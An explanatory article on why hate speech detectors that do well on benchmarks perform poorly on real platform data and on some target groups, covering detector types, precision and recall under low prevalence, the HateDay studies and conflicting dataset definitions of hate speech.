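# Why hate speech detectors that score well on benchmarks fail on some groups and some kinds of hate

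## How hate speech detectors work and how they are tested

A hate speech detector is a program that takes a text and returns a label or score for whether it is hate speech. Social media companies, newspapers with comment sections and forum operators use detectors because people post far more than human moderators can read. Researchers use them to measure how much abuse circulates online. Work on the task began in the early 2010s, and many detectors now score well on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of labelled texts used to test and compare them. Detectors with good scores may still miss hostility towards particular groups, miss hate that contains no offensive word, and flag posts in which people use an old insult about themselves.

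### What a detector has to tell apart

The survey *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) defines hate speech as speech that directly attacks a group or one of its members, or promotes hate towards them, because of an actual or perceived aspect of identity such as ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation. The group under attack is called the target group. The definition excludes insults unrelated to identity, such as one driver calling another an idiot over a parking space. Lawmakers, platforms and researchers disagree about exactly what counts as hate speech, so this is only a working definition.

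Explicit hate uses slurs, insults or open threats. "Deaf people are too stupid to drive" is a mild example. Implicit hate conveys hostility without such words, through stereotype, irony or coded reference. "A Roma family has moved in next door, so count your spoons" contains no rude words, and a reader who didn't know the stereotype that Roma steal would miss the point. Some users have tried to get past moderators by giving hateful meanings to ordinary words, and Yin and Zubiaga list "Skype", "Google" and "banana" as examples.

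Reclaimed slurs present the opposite problem, because the word is offensive but the post is not. A slur is reclaimed when members of the group it was coined to insult use it without contempt, as when a gay man writes "Queer and proud, see you all at the parade." Members of the group that a word refers to are the in-group, and everyone else is the out-group. Chance and Chang (2026) explain in *Policy Over Purpose* that reclaiming a slur lets a community use it for solidarity, though the word can still hurt. The same word can therefore be affectionate in one post and abusive in another.

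A detector can make two kinds of error, and both do harm. If it misses hate, the abuse stays up and can damage its targets' mental health and drive them out of the conversation. If it flags harmless speech, a platform may remove the post or penalise its author. When the post uses a reclaimed slur, the author is often a member of the group that hate speech rules are meant to protect.

### Four kinds of detector

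Suppose someone posts the sentence about deaf drivers, and four websites each check it with a different kind of detector.

One site runs a fine-tuned encoder, a type of model whose best-known example is BERT, released by Google in 2018. The model cuts the post into words and word fragments and turns each into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then adjusts each list based on the others, so that the numbers for "stupid" depend on the words "deaf people" earlier in the sentence. A final layer converts the result into a probability for each label, say 0.94 for hate and 0.06 for not hate, and the site acts on the higher one. Google trained BERT on ordinary English by having it fill in blanked-out words. Everything specific to hate speech comes from a later stage, fine-tuning, in which developers run the model on thousands of labelled posts and adjust its internal numbers whenever its output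 differs from the label. With no written definition of hate speech to follow, the model learns whatever patterns separate the posts labelled hateful from the rest, including accidental ones.

Encoders are small by current standards. *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses one with 184 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) alongside a language model with eight billion. It describes encoders such as BERT and its relative RoBERTa as efficient to deploy, which matters to a site that has to check every comment as it arrives.

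Some sites use a scoring service instead of running a model themselves. Their developers send each post over the internet to a company and get numbers back. The most influential such service is Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a unit of Google, has offered free of charge since 2017. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, a critical history of the tool by Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026). A site names the attributes it wants scored, and the service returns a score between 0 and 1 for each. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* puts toxicity first among these attributes and defines it as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to make someone leave a discussion. Toxicity is broader than hate speech and can include a quarrel over a parking space. Another attribute, identity attack, is closer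 to hate speech, and researchers often use it as a stand-in.

To turn a score into a decision, somebody has to choose a threshold, the value above which a post is flagged. A plugin for the forum software Discourse, for example, let administrators set one threshold for warning users before they posted and another for sending a post to moderators. Choosing a threshold is difficult because a Perspective score of 0.9 does not mean that nine in ten readers would object, or that the post is very severe. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection that was half toxic and half not, unlike any real comment section. They add that the service scores only the first 501 characters of a text and takes no account of who wrote it or what came before. The gay man's post about the parade would therefore get the same score if a stranger had sent it to him as a taunt.

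A guard model, the third site's choice, is a language model trained to judge whether text breaks a safety policy. Meta's Llama Guard is a prominent family of these models. Version 3 uses 14 hazard categories, and the one for hate covers content that "demeans or dehumanizes people on the basis of their sensitive, personal characteristics". Given the post about deaf drivers, the model outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the category's code. Other guard models return their verdicts in other forms, as Chance and Chang describe. Google's ShieldGemma takes a policy and a text and computes the probability that the answer to whether the text violates the policy is "Yes" rather than "No". WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, answers three yes-or-no questions: whether a user's request is harmful, whether a chatbot's response is harmful, and whether that response is a refusal. These outputs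 reflect the fact that developers built guard models mainly to police conversations between people and chatbots, which differ somewhat from a quarrel between two strangers on a forum.

The operator of the last site gives a general language model, like those behind ChatGPT, a policy written in ordinary prose that defines hate speech and lists exceptions, such as news reports that quote abuse. The model receives the policy and the post together and generates an answer, often after some written reasoning. In this case, the reasoning might be that the post calls deaf people stupid as a group, that the policy lists disability as a protected characteristic, and that the post therefore breaks the rule. If the operator removed disability from the list, the same model should clear the post without retraining, though only testing can show whether models actually follow such edits.

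Guard models and general models have become harder to tell apart. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two downloadable models that are fine-tuned for safety classification but apply whatever policy a developer supplies. In Mozilla.ai's documentation for *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the policy becomes the system message (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation), the model generates its reasoning, and the reply ends with VIOLATION or SAFE. Digital Watch's *OpenAI unveils new gpt-oss-safeguard models for adaptive content safety* contrasts this with traditional classifiers, which infer a policy from labelled examples, and notes that the newer method needs a lot of computing power.

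### Which detectors are in use in late 2026

All four kinds are still in use in December 2026, but the best-known example of one kind, Perspective API, is about to shut down. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* states that it "will remain active until December 31, 2026". Jigsaw explains that AI has advanced and that demand for a standalone tool has fallen. It stopped accepting requests for access in February 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another product. After the closure, researchers will be unable to rerun published results that depend on live Perspective scores. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study the tool, and they have released its scores for 5.9 million text snippets so that some comparison remains possible.

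Several replacements for Perspective are available. Detoxify is an open classifier trained on data that Jigsaw published for a series of public competitions. OpenAI runs a free moderation service that returns scores in thirteen categories, so scoring services will still exist after Perspective shuts down. Anyone with the hardware can also run the guard models.

The largest platforms are moving towards language models. In March, Meta (2026) announced in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules, each once it consistently outperformed existing methods. People would still make the highest-risk decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) identifies the new tools as built on large language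 models. The early successes Meta listed involve scams, impersonation, account theft and sexual solicitation, but not hate speech. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that AI was doing half of the company's content review by June. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Meta wanted AI to do more than 90% of the review for some formats by the end of the year.

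In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, expects language models to help prevent wrongful removals and improve moderation in languages with little training data. It also warns that they struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the AI systems often miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports both their account and the company's reply that its newer systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10 percent more violations. Those figures are averages, which can improve even as mistakes accumulate in one language or against one group, so they do not rule out what the employees describe.

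### How a benchmark is made

A benchmark starts with a definition and a set of labels, and these differ even among benchmarks that all use the name "hate speech". Among the datasets that Yin and Zubiaga list, one has labels for racism and sexism, another separates hate speech from merely offensive language, and a third, which Jigsaw released in 2018, has six labels, including "toxic" and "identity hate".

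Next they collect texts, most often from Twitter, but also from Wikipedia, Reddit, YouTube and the comments on Fox News. Hateful posts are rare, so dataset makers often search for particular words or hashtags instead of sampling at random. A newer option is to have language models write the texts. HateBenchSet, which Zhang and colleagues use, consists of 7,838 machine-written samples about 34 identity groups.

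Then annotators, who may be specialists or crowd workers paid through an online platform, label each text. Several annotators usually judge the same text, and the dataset's makers usually keep only the majority label and discard the individual votes. The Measuring Hate Speech dataset instead gives each text a score on a continuous scale of severity, so users who want a yes-or-no label have to choose a cutoff. IYKYK, a set of 300 posts containing slurs, has at least five annotators from the relevant community for every post and publishes all their answers.

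A dataset's makers or later users divide its labelled texts into training data and test data. Developers fine-tune an encoder on the training data and keep the test data hidden from it, since a model could otherwise do well by memorising answers. They can test a guard model or a general language model without this fine-tuning. Yin and Zubiaga point out that the procedure assumes the training texts, the test texts and the posts the detector will meet in future all come from the same distribution. Splitting one collection at random nearly ensures that the training and test texts match, but it does not ensure that future posts will match them.

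### How researchers score a detector

To score a detector, researchers run it on the test texts and compare its predictions with the labels. A test set might, for example, contain 1,000 posts, 100 of them hateful.

| | Detector flags it | Detector does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled hateful | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Labelled not hateful | 30 | 870 | 900 |
| Total | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |

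The 30 harmless posts that the detector flagged are false positives, and the 40 hateful posts it missed are false negatives. All the common scores are calculated from these four inner counts.

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that match the label, (60 + 870) / 1,000, or 93%. A program that never flagged anything would still reach 90%, because only 100 of the 1,000 posts are hateful. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, 60 / 90, or 67%. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the detector flags, 60 / 100, or 60%. Low precision means much of what the detector flags is legitimate speech, and low recall means much of the abuse stays up.

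F1 combines precision and recall in one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This detector's F1 score, the harmonic mean of its precision and recall, is 63%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a detector can't score well by excelling at only one. A program that flagged all 1,000 posts would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 10%. The ordinary average of those is 55%, but the F1 score is 18%.

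Many papers report macro-averaged F1, which is the plain average of two F1 scores, one for finding hateful posts and one for finding harmless posts. Harmless posts are easy to identify here, with an F1 of 96%, so the macro-averaged F1 is 80%. The same verdicts have now produced scores of 93%, 80% and 63%, so readers have to check which score a paper is reporting.

For detectors that return a score, all these figures also depend on the threshold. Lowering it catches more hate but usually flags more harmless posts too, so recall rises and precision tends to fall. To avoid choosing one threshold, researchers can plot precision against recall at every threshold and report the area under the curve, called average precision.

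Platforms publish similar figures with a different denominator. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states, under "enforcement precision", that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter of 2025. The denominator is everything posted, and the figure covers all of Meta's rules together. The same calculation for the invented detector gives an error rate of 3% (30 / 1,000), although a third of the posts it flagged were harmless.

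## How a high test score can hide poor detection

In the invented test set, 100 of the 1,000 posts were hateful. The share is far lower on large platforms, where *NaijaHate* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates from 0.003% to 0.7% of posts. This share is called prevalence, and a detector's precision depends heavily on it. Overall scores also depend on which groups the hateful texts attack. A detector can therefore do well on a benchmark and then send moderators large numbers of harmless posts, or miss most of the hate aimed at one small group.

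### When hateful posts are rare

Suppose a detector flags 90% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones (its false positive rate). Its developers test it on 100,000 posts, 30% of them hateful. That share is realistic for a dataset collected by searching for offensive words; it was 33% in the NaijaHate sample collected that way. A forum then runs the detector on 100,000 ordinary posts, 0.7% of them hateful.

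| | Test set, 30% hateful | Forum, 0.7% hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 30,000 | 700 |
| Hateful posts flagged | 27,000 | 630 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 3,500 | 4,965 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 88.5% | 11.3% |
| F1 | 89.3% | 20.0% |
| Accuracy | 93.5% | 95.0% |

The detector is the same in both columns, yet almost nine in ten of the posts it flags on the forum are harmless. The formula for precision shows why:

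precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

For the forum this is 0.0063 / (0.0063 + 0.04965), or 11.3%. The false positive rate is small, but it applies to 99,300 harmless posts, while the recall applies to only 700 hateful ones. Accuracy gives no warning:

accuracy = recall × prevalence + (1 − false positive rate) × (1 − prevalence)

It even rises slightly, because the forum has more of the harmless posts that the detector gets right 95% of the time.

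To reach 88.5% precision on the forum with the same recall, the developers would have to cut the false positive rate from 5% to about 0.08%, or one harmless post in 1,200. Many test sets are too small to measure a rate that low. In a test set with 2,000 harmless posts, the developers would expect fewer than two false positives.

### When one group receives little of the hate

Now suppose that a test set has 10,000 hateful posts, of which 300 attack deaf people. The detector flags 90 of those 300, a recall of 30%, and 8,924 of the other 9,700, a recall of 92%. Overall recall is the average of the groups' recalls, weighted by how much of the hate each group receives:

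overall recall = sum over groups of (group's share of hateful posts × recall for that group)

If 3% of hateful posts are about deaf people, and a detector catches 30% of those and 92% of the rest, its overall recall is 0.03 × 0.30 + 0.97 × 0.92, or 90.1%. Overall recall would be 89.2% if the detector missed every hateful post about deaf people and 92.2% if it caught them all. Developers who look only at the overall score could easily take the difference for noise.

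The remedy is to calculate a separate score for each group, which requires enough examples of each. If the test set had only 1,000 hateful posts, 30 of them about deaf people, and the detector flagged nine of those 30, a 95% confidence interval for its recall on hateful posts about deaf people would run from about 17% to 48%.

False alarms also need to be measured by group, since a detector may flag too many harmless posts that mention a particular one. One measure takes the gap between the overall false positive rate and the rate for texts containing a particular identity term (a neutral word for a group, such as "gay" or "Muslim"), then adds up the gaps for all the terms. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of such measures, calls this the false positive equality difference. There is a similar measure for false negatives. Both depend on the threshold, so a detector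 that treats groups alike at one threshold may not at another.

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw, 2019) proposed measures that need no threshold. They are based on AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen hateful text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means the detector orders every such pair correctly, and random scoring gets 0.5. The paper splits the test set into texts that mention a given identity (the subgroup) and the rest (the background), then calculates AUC for three combinations of hateful and harmless texts from these two sets.

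The last column of the table shows these measures for the detector that misses hate against deaf people, assuming it wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts, whether or not they mention deafness. The detector gives only yes-or-no verdicts, so many pairs of hateful and harmless posts tie. If each tie counts as half, AUC equals (1 + recall − false positive rate) / 2.

| Measure | Hateful texts from | Harmless texts from | What a low value means | Example |
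|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | subgroup | subgroup | The detector can't separate hateful from harmless texts about the group | 0.625 |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | background | subgroup | Harmless texts about the group score too high | 0.935 |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | subgroup | background | Hateful texts about the group score too low | 0.625 |

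The missed hate shows up in the low BNSP value but not in the overall recall of 90.1%. In practice, Borkan and colleagues found the opposite fault in an early version of Perspective API. On short artificial sentences, its BPSN AUC for the word "homosexual" was 0.43, so harmless sentences with that word usually scored higher than toxic sentences without it. The subgroup AUC was 0.98, so among sentences containing the word, the model still almost always scored toxic ones above harmless ones. A later version, trained with extra harmless examples, had a BPSN AUC of 0.91. Both versions date from 2019 or earlier.

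These AUC measures miss shifts in scores that are too small to rank a harmless text above a toxic one. Borkan and colleagues therefore added the average equality gap, which compares texts with the same label. It is 0.5 minus the probability that a background text scores higher than a subgroup text, calculated separately for toxic and harmless texts. A gap of zero means neither tends to score higher, and 0.5 means the subgroup text always does. In the early Perspective model, harmless sentences with "queer" had a gap of 0.28 despite a BPSN AUC of 0.99. They usually scored higher than other harmless sentences but nearly always lower than toxic background sentences, so a site with a low threshold might flag them.

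AUC has its own weakness because it doesn't account for prevalence. The detector in the earlier example has an AUC of 0.925 on both the test set and the forum, but its precision is 88.5% on the test set and 11.3% on the forum. Per-group AUC can reveal unequal treatment, but a site also needs to know the detector's precision at the prevalence of hate speech on that site.

Some newer benchmarks do report scores by target. In *ParsHate* (2026), a dataset of Persian texts, Llama 3, a model from 2024, had an F1 of 0.89 for political targets but close to zero for rarer ones such as ethnicity and occupation, because it missed so much of the hate against them. GPT-5, from 2025, often had a recall above 60% for the rarer targets, but its precision was low. An average dominated by political hate would favour Llama 3 and hide how much hate against the rarer targets it misses.

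### HateDay: detectors on a random day of Twitter

*HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests how detectors perform at real prevalence. It uses tweets drawn at random from a collection of everything posted on Twitter in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022, about 375 million tweets. The sample excludes retweets and contains 240,000 tweets, with 20,000 in each of eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and 20,000 from each of four countries where Twitter users write mainly in English (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States).

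Three annotators labelled each tweet, and the majority label was final. The annotators had first practised on older datasets until their agreement reached 0.7 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure for which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The guidelines defined a tweet as hateful if it promoted violence or directly attacked, abused or threatened people because of a perceived characteristic such as race, gender or political affiliation, so "Greens are vermin" was hateful. Insults, threats and swearing without such a target were offensive, and everything else was neutral. All three annotators agreed on 93.4% of tweets, though high agreement is easier to reach when the great majority of tweets are neutral.

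On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. Offensive tweets were 2.5 to 19 times as common as hateful ones, depending on the language or country.

For each language or country, the researchers tested up to five of the most downloaded open detection models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, as of August 2024. They also tested Perspective API's identity attack score and two general language models from 2024, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, each with eight billion parameters. They asked each language model three times whether a tweet was hateful and used the share of yes answers as its score. This allows only four possible scores, so many tweets tie in the ranking, which probably lowered the language models' measured performance.

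The researchers also ran the detectors on two more familiar kinds of test: a 10% sample of the existing academic datasets for each language or country, and HateCheck, a functional test made up of short written cases that each probe one ability. Mean average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on HateDay. Perspective API, usually the best of the detectors, scored 95.1% on the English functional tests and 10.1% on the English tweets in HateDay. French was an exception to the steep fall from academic data to HateDay, as Perspective's score dropped only from 40.1% to 37.7%.

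Even the best detector could not get both precision and recall above 50% at any threshold, in any language or country. The highest F1 was 47%, for India.

### What the detectors got wrong

Many of the false alarms were rude posts that attack no group. Tonneau and colleagues found that, on average, 32.3% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample were offensive but not hateful. In the Arabic, English, Portuguese, American and Kenyan samples, these tweets outnumbered hateful ones at the top of the ranking. Both kinds of tweet contain swearing and insults, and a random sample has far more tweets that are only offensive, so a detector that confuses the two even occasionally produces many false alarms. Other false alarms quoted someone else's hate to question it, or were replies that nobody could judge without the tweet they answered.

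Detectors missed hateful tweets more often when the annotators had disagreed about them. Among the missed tweets, political hate was overrepresented in ten of the twelve samples and gender-based hate in seven, while religious hate was underrepresented in ten.

The best detector tended to do better where academic datasets focused on the groups that people actually attack. For each language and country, the researchers compared how often existing datasets covered each type of target with how often hateful tweets attacked it. The closeness of the match had a correlation of 0.76 with the detector's average precision, while the number of labelled examples available had no significant correlation with it.

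The finding is plausible but rests on twelve data points, and a standard 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.33 to 0.93. Perspective was the best detector in ten of the twelve samples, but Jigsaw has not made public the data it used to fine-tune Perspective, so the academic datasets are only a rough guide to its training data. Differences in how common hate was in each sample may also confound the result. India had a close match and the highest average precision, but it also had the most hate, which raises average precision by itself.

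### How much of the drop is arithmetic

A detector that scores texts at random has an average precision roughly equal to the share of texts that are hateful. That is about 0.7% on HateDay, but 30% on a test set where 30% of the texts are hateful. HateCheck's cases were written for the test, so its share of hateful texts was a design choice, and academic datasets usually contain far more hate than a random sample does. The figures of 87.2%, 40% and 9.4% are therefore not directly comparable, and part of the drop would occur even if the detectors separated hateful from harmless texts equally well in all three tests.

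The precision formula gives a rough estimate of this effect. A detector with 40% precision on a test set that is 30% hateful would have about 1% precision at a prevalence of 0.7%, if its recall and false positive rate stayed the same. The conversion is loose because average precision summarises a whole curve, but it suggests that prevalence alone could account for an even larger fall than the one from 40% to 9.4%. The real fall was smaller, probably because most random harmless tweets are easy to classify, since they rarely contain the words that appear in a dataset collected by searching for insults.

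HateDay's main comparison shows that detectors have very low precision on real tweets, which is what matters to a platform deciding whether to remove posts automatically. But the comparison can't show that detectors judge individual texts worse on real tweets than on benchmarks.

Other evidence shows that some detectors do lose their ability to tell hateful texts from other texts. For the NaijaHate study, Tonneau and colleagues tested an encoder fine-tuned on American English posts. Its average precision was 84.2% on unseen posts from the same dataset, but 51.8% on Nigerian tweets that other detectors had scored highly, which is barely better than random scoring. These tweets were hard by design, but half were hateful, so rarity can't explain the low score. On 30,000 random Nigerian tweets, of which 0.16% were hateful, the same encoder scored 0.6%, while an encoder fine-tuned on Nigerian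 tweets scored 29.7%. Prevalence can't explain that gap because both were tested on the same tweets, although the encoders also differed in their original training. Yin and Zubiaga likewise describe F1 scores falling by about 30 points when researchers moved detectors from one dataset to another.

Prevalence also distorts comparisons within HateDay. Perspective's average precision was 42.9% for Indian tweets and 10.1% for English ones, but hate was about four times as common in the Indian sample. In both cases, Perspective's average precision was about 25 times what random scoring would achieve. That ratio is a crude measure, but it casts doubt on ranking countries by average precision alone.

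The samples also contain few hateful tweets, only 31 in Kenya's case. Perspective's score there was 9.1%, give or take 6.1 points.

### Later tests on representative data

The results for the small language models in HateDay are weak evidence of how larger and newer ones perform. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same research group, included GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in 2025. The study expanded the sample to 540,000 tweets from the same day and labelled them under Twitter's policy at the time, which did not protect political affiliation. Under this narrower definition, an average of 0.29% of tweets were hateful.

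GPT-5.1 reached high recall only with very low precision. Perspective API was again the best of the older detectors in every language, with an average precision of 31% in French, 11% in English and 2% in Turkish. Offensive tweets made up 38% of the top 0.5% of tweets by score. There are too few hateful tweets to fill that top 0.5%, so even a perfect detector would have to include some that aren't hateful, but it would not need to favour offensive ones.

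The GPT-5.1 result is weakened by a mismatch between the definitions of hate speech that the model and the annotators were using. The annotators looked for direct attacks and incitement to violence. The prompt described hate speech as often including "subtle or implicit negativity toward a group", and it covered more characteristics. Some of the model's false alarms may therefore have been correct under the prompt. The model also had to answer with a single digit, so the researchers could not adjust a threshold to trade recall for precision. The result applies to one 2025 model with one prompt, and a prompt closer to the annotators' definition might improve precision considerably.

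Researchers have since begun to test detectors on Bluesky, a social network that publishes both its posts and its moderation labels. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) evaluates the platform's own moderation. People judged 83.7% of the labels correct in a sample of 1,000 posts the service had labelled, but the service had caught only 22.2% of the harmful posts in a random sample of 1,000. A service like this can look reliable to someone who checks only what it flags. The figures cover nine categories, including pornography and self-harm, so they don't measure hate speech detection alone.

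*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tests general AI models on four samples of 1,000 Bluesky posts each. One is random, one contains posts that the platform labelled, one contains unlabelled posts that closely resemble the labelled ones, and one contains posts from verified organisations, where nearly every flag is a false alarm. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) also reports results for each kind of sample separately, so that a good score on posts chosen for their harmfulness isn't mistaken for a good score on ordinary traffic.

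Annotators have to read hundreds of harmless posts in a random sample to find one hateful one. Giving posts with high detector scores a greater chance of selection reduces this work, but the estimate then has to correct for the unequal chances. A post that had a one in ten chance of selection, for example, counts as ten posts. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system that combines similar sampling with labels from a language model to produce daily estimates with confidence intervals. Errors in those labels can still make the estimates wrong, so people have to check the language model against trusted examples.

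### How much human review it would take

A detector that is too imprecise to remove posts by itself can still choose which posts people should look at. The workload follows from the same quantities as before:

share of posts to review = recall × prevalence / precision

For the invented detector on the forum, this is 0.9 × 0.007 / 0.113, or about 5.6% of all posts.

Tonneau and colleagues calculated that, with the best detector for each HateDay sample, moderators would have to review at least 10% of all tweets to find more than 80% of the hate. That means reviewing 19,300 tweets a day for Kenya and 5.1 million for English. In Turkish, moderators who reviewed 10% of tweets would find only about 40% of the hate. If they reviewed 1% of tweets, they would find between 20% and 40% of the hate in most languages and countries.

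Tonneau and colleagues are more optimistic in the 2026 study. They found half of the hateful tweets in the top 3.2% by score, and they argue that hate persists because platforms spend too little on review. They simulated a system in which moderators read the highest-ranked tweets first, three moderators judge each tweet, and each moderator reviews 100 tweets an hour. With the number of moderators Twitter had reported, this would have prevented an average of 24.5% of users' engagement with hateful tweets across six languages, but almost none in Arabic, Spanish or Portuguese. Preventing 80% would have cost 1.3% of the company's annual revenue for English, but 7.9% for all eight languages together, largely because detectors did so badly in Arabic and Turkish. The argument about spending is therefore much stronger for English than for Arabic or Turkish.

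The 80% target is also a share of the engagement with hateful tweets (likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes), not of the tweets themselves. Finding 80% of the tweets would cost 16.6% of revenue. The two targets differ in cost because 11% of hateful tweets drew 80% of the engagement, while two-thirds drew none. The simulation ranked tweets by multiplying the detector's score by the logarithm of one plus the engagement, so a tweet with no engagement scored zero. An abusive reply read only by the person it attacks would go to the bottom of the queue, however hateful it was.

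## Unclear and conflicting definitions of hate speech

Precision and recall are calculated on the assumption that a benchmark's labels are correct. But the labels depend on a definition of hate speech, and two careful annotators who follow different definitions can label the same post in opposite ways. A detector's score therefore depends partly on which definition the benchmark's makers chose.

### One post under three definitions

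The post "Men should not be allowed to teach in nursery schools" contains no slur, insult or threat, but it calls for barring men from a job because of their gender.

The definition in the United Nations' *Understanding hate speech*, taken from the UN's strategy on the subject, covers communication that "attacks or uses pejorative or discriminatory language" about people "on the basis of who they are", including their gender. The post counts as hate speech under this definition because it includes "discriminatory" language. Without that word, an annotator would have to argue that the post attacks or belittles men.

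The guidelines of the Dynamically Generated Hate Speech Dataset (2021), about 41,000 texts created by annotators working in a loop with a detector, lead to the opposite label. They too define hate as abuse aimed at a group's characteristics, including gender, but they also list identities that are out of scope. *DefVerify* (Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens, 2024) quotes this list as "including men, white people, and heterosexuals". Because the post is about men, this exclusion alone is enough to keep it from being labelled hateful. If the post were about women, the exclusion would not apply, and an annotator could label it hateful under the guidelines' category for subtle abuse.

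Llama Guard 3's policy classifies a text as unsafe if it "demeans or dehumanizes" people. The post calls for exclusion but doesn't call men inferior, so a literal reader would mark it safe. A reader who takes it as a hint that men are a danger to children would find it demeaning and mark it unsafe. The label depends on how negative a text must be to count as demeaning, and annotators disagree about that.

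No higher authority can settle which label is right. The United Nations page acknowledges that international law has no universal definition of hate speech.

### What dataset makers write down

Many datasets have no definition of their own. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 datasets in 36 languages, including some on abusive or offensive language more broadly. Of these, 23 (17%) came with no definition, 71 (53%) used an earlier one, and 41 (30%) had a new one. Among the definitions, 60% specified the basis of the hate, such as religion, 47% divided hate into subtypes, and 36% referred to intent, such as inciting violence. The survey relied on published papers, and annotators may have received fuller instructions than the papers include. Outsiders can rarely check those instructions. Khurana and colleagues, for example, could use the annotation guidelines of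 only one of the six datasets they studied.

Datasets that share a definition's wording can still follow different rules, because the borrowed sentence is often only part of them. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) collects 20 definitions from research, platforms, official documents and chatbots, and several match almost word for word. One sentence, about communication that disparages people for a characteristic such as race or religion, comes from an encyclopedia of the American constitution published in 2000. A 2018 dataset reuses it, as does HatEval (2019), which covers only hate against immigrants and women. The Dynamically Generated dataset likewise takes its core sentence from a 2012 paper, but adds the exclusion of men.

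Khurana and colleagues broke down the hate speech definitions of six widely used English datasets, three of which are known by their creators' surnames. The table shows four of the points they checked.

| Dataset | Men or white people as targets | Insults to a group | Stereotypes | Incitement to violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talat and Hovy (2016) | Excluded | Included | Included | Included |
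| Davidson (2017) | Not mentioned | Included | Not mentioned | Included |
| Founta (2018) | Not mentioned | Included | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Measuring Hate Speech (2020) | Included | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Included |
| HateXplain (2021) | Included | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Dynamically Generated (2021) | Excluded | Included | Included | Included |

Two datasets have definitions that contradict those of two others on whether men can be targets of hate speech. Gaps in the definitions may matter as much as the contradictions, because each annotator has to make up their own rule for cases the definitions don't cover.

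### From the definition to the detector

Encoders learn only from labels, so they may not learn a dataset's definition even when it is clear. Khurana and colleagues fine-tuned two encoders, RoBERTa (2019) and fBERT (2021), on each of the six datasets. They then tested the models on HateCheck, after adding cases about men and white people and adjusting the correct answers to fit each dataset's definition.

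Most of the resulting detectors failed on points that their definitions covered. Those trained on Measuring Hate Speech missed hate against men, although the dataset's definition includes dominant groups. Only 120 of the 528 training texts that mentioned men were labelled hateful, and the labels were inconsistent. One text calling men trash was labelled hateful, but two others were not. Detectors trained on the Dynamically Generated dataset flagged attacks on white people as hate, although its definition excludes them. A likely reason is that many of the dataset's texts containing the word "white" express white supremacy. Of all its texts containing the word, 746 were hateful and 394 were not, so the detectors probably learned to treat the word itself as a sign of hate. These explanations come from keyword searches, which can suggest a cause but not establish it.

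Khurana and colleagues also checked whether detectors transfer better between datasets with similar definitions, and found no such tendency. A detector trained on the Dynamically Generated dataset found 95% of the hateful texts in HateXplain, even though the two datasets' definitions disagree about men. The comparison counted only hateful texts, so it favours detectors that label many texts as hateful. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that a shared definition alone would make datasets compatible.

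### Labels that share a name but not a meaning

In *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020) compared the guidelines of six datasets and found conflicting definitions. Talat and Hovy counted a tweet as hateful if it criticised a minority without a well-founded argument, while Davidson's definition required an expression of hatred or an intent to insult, humiliate or derogate.

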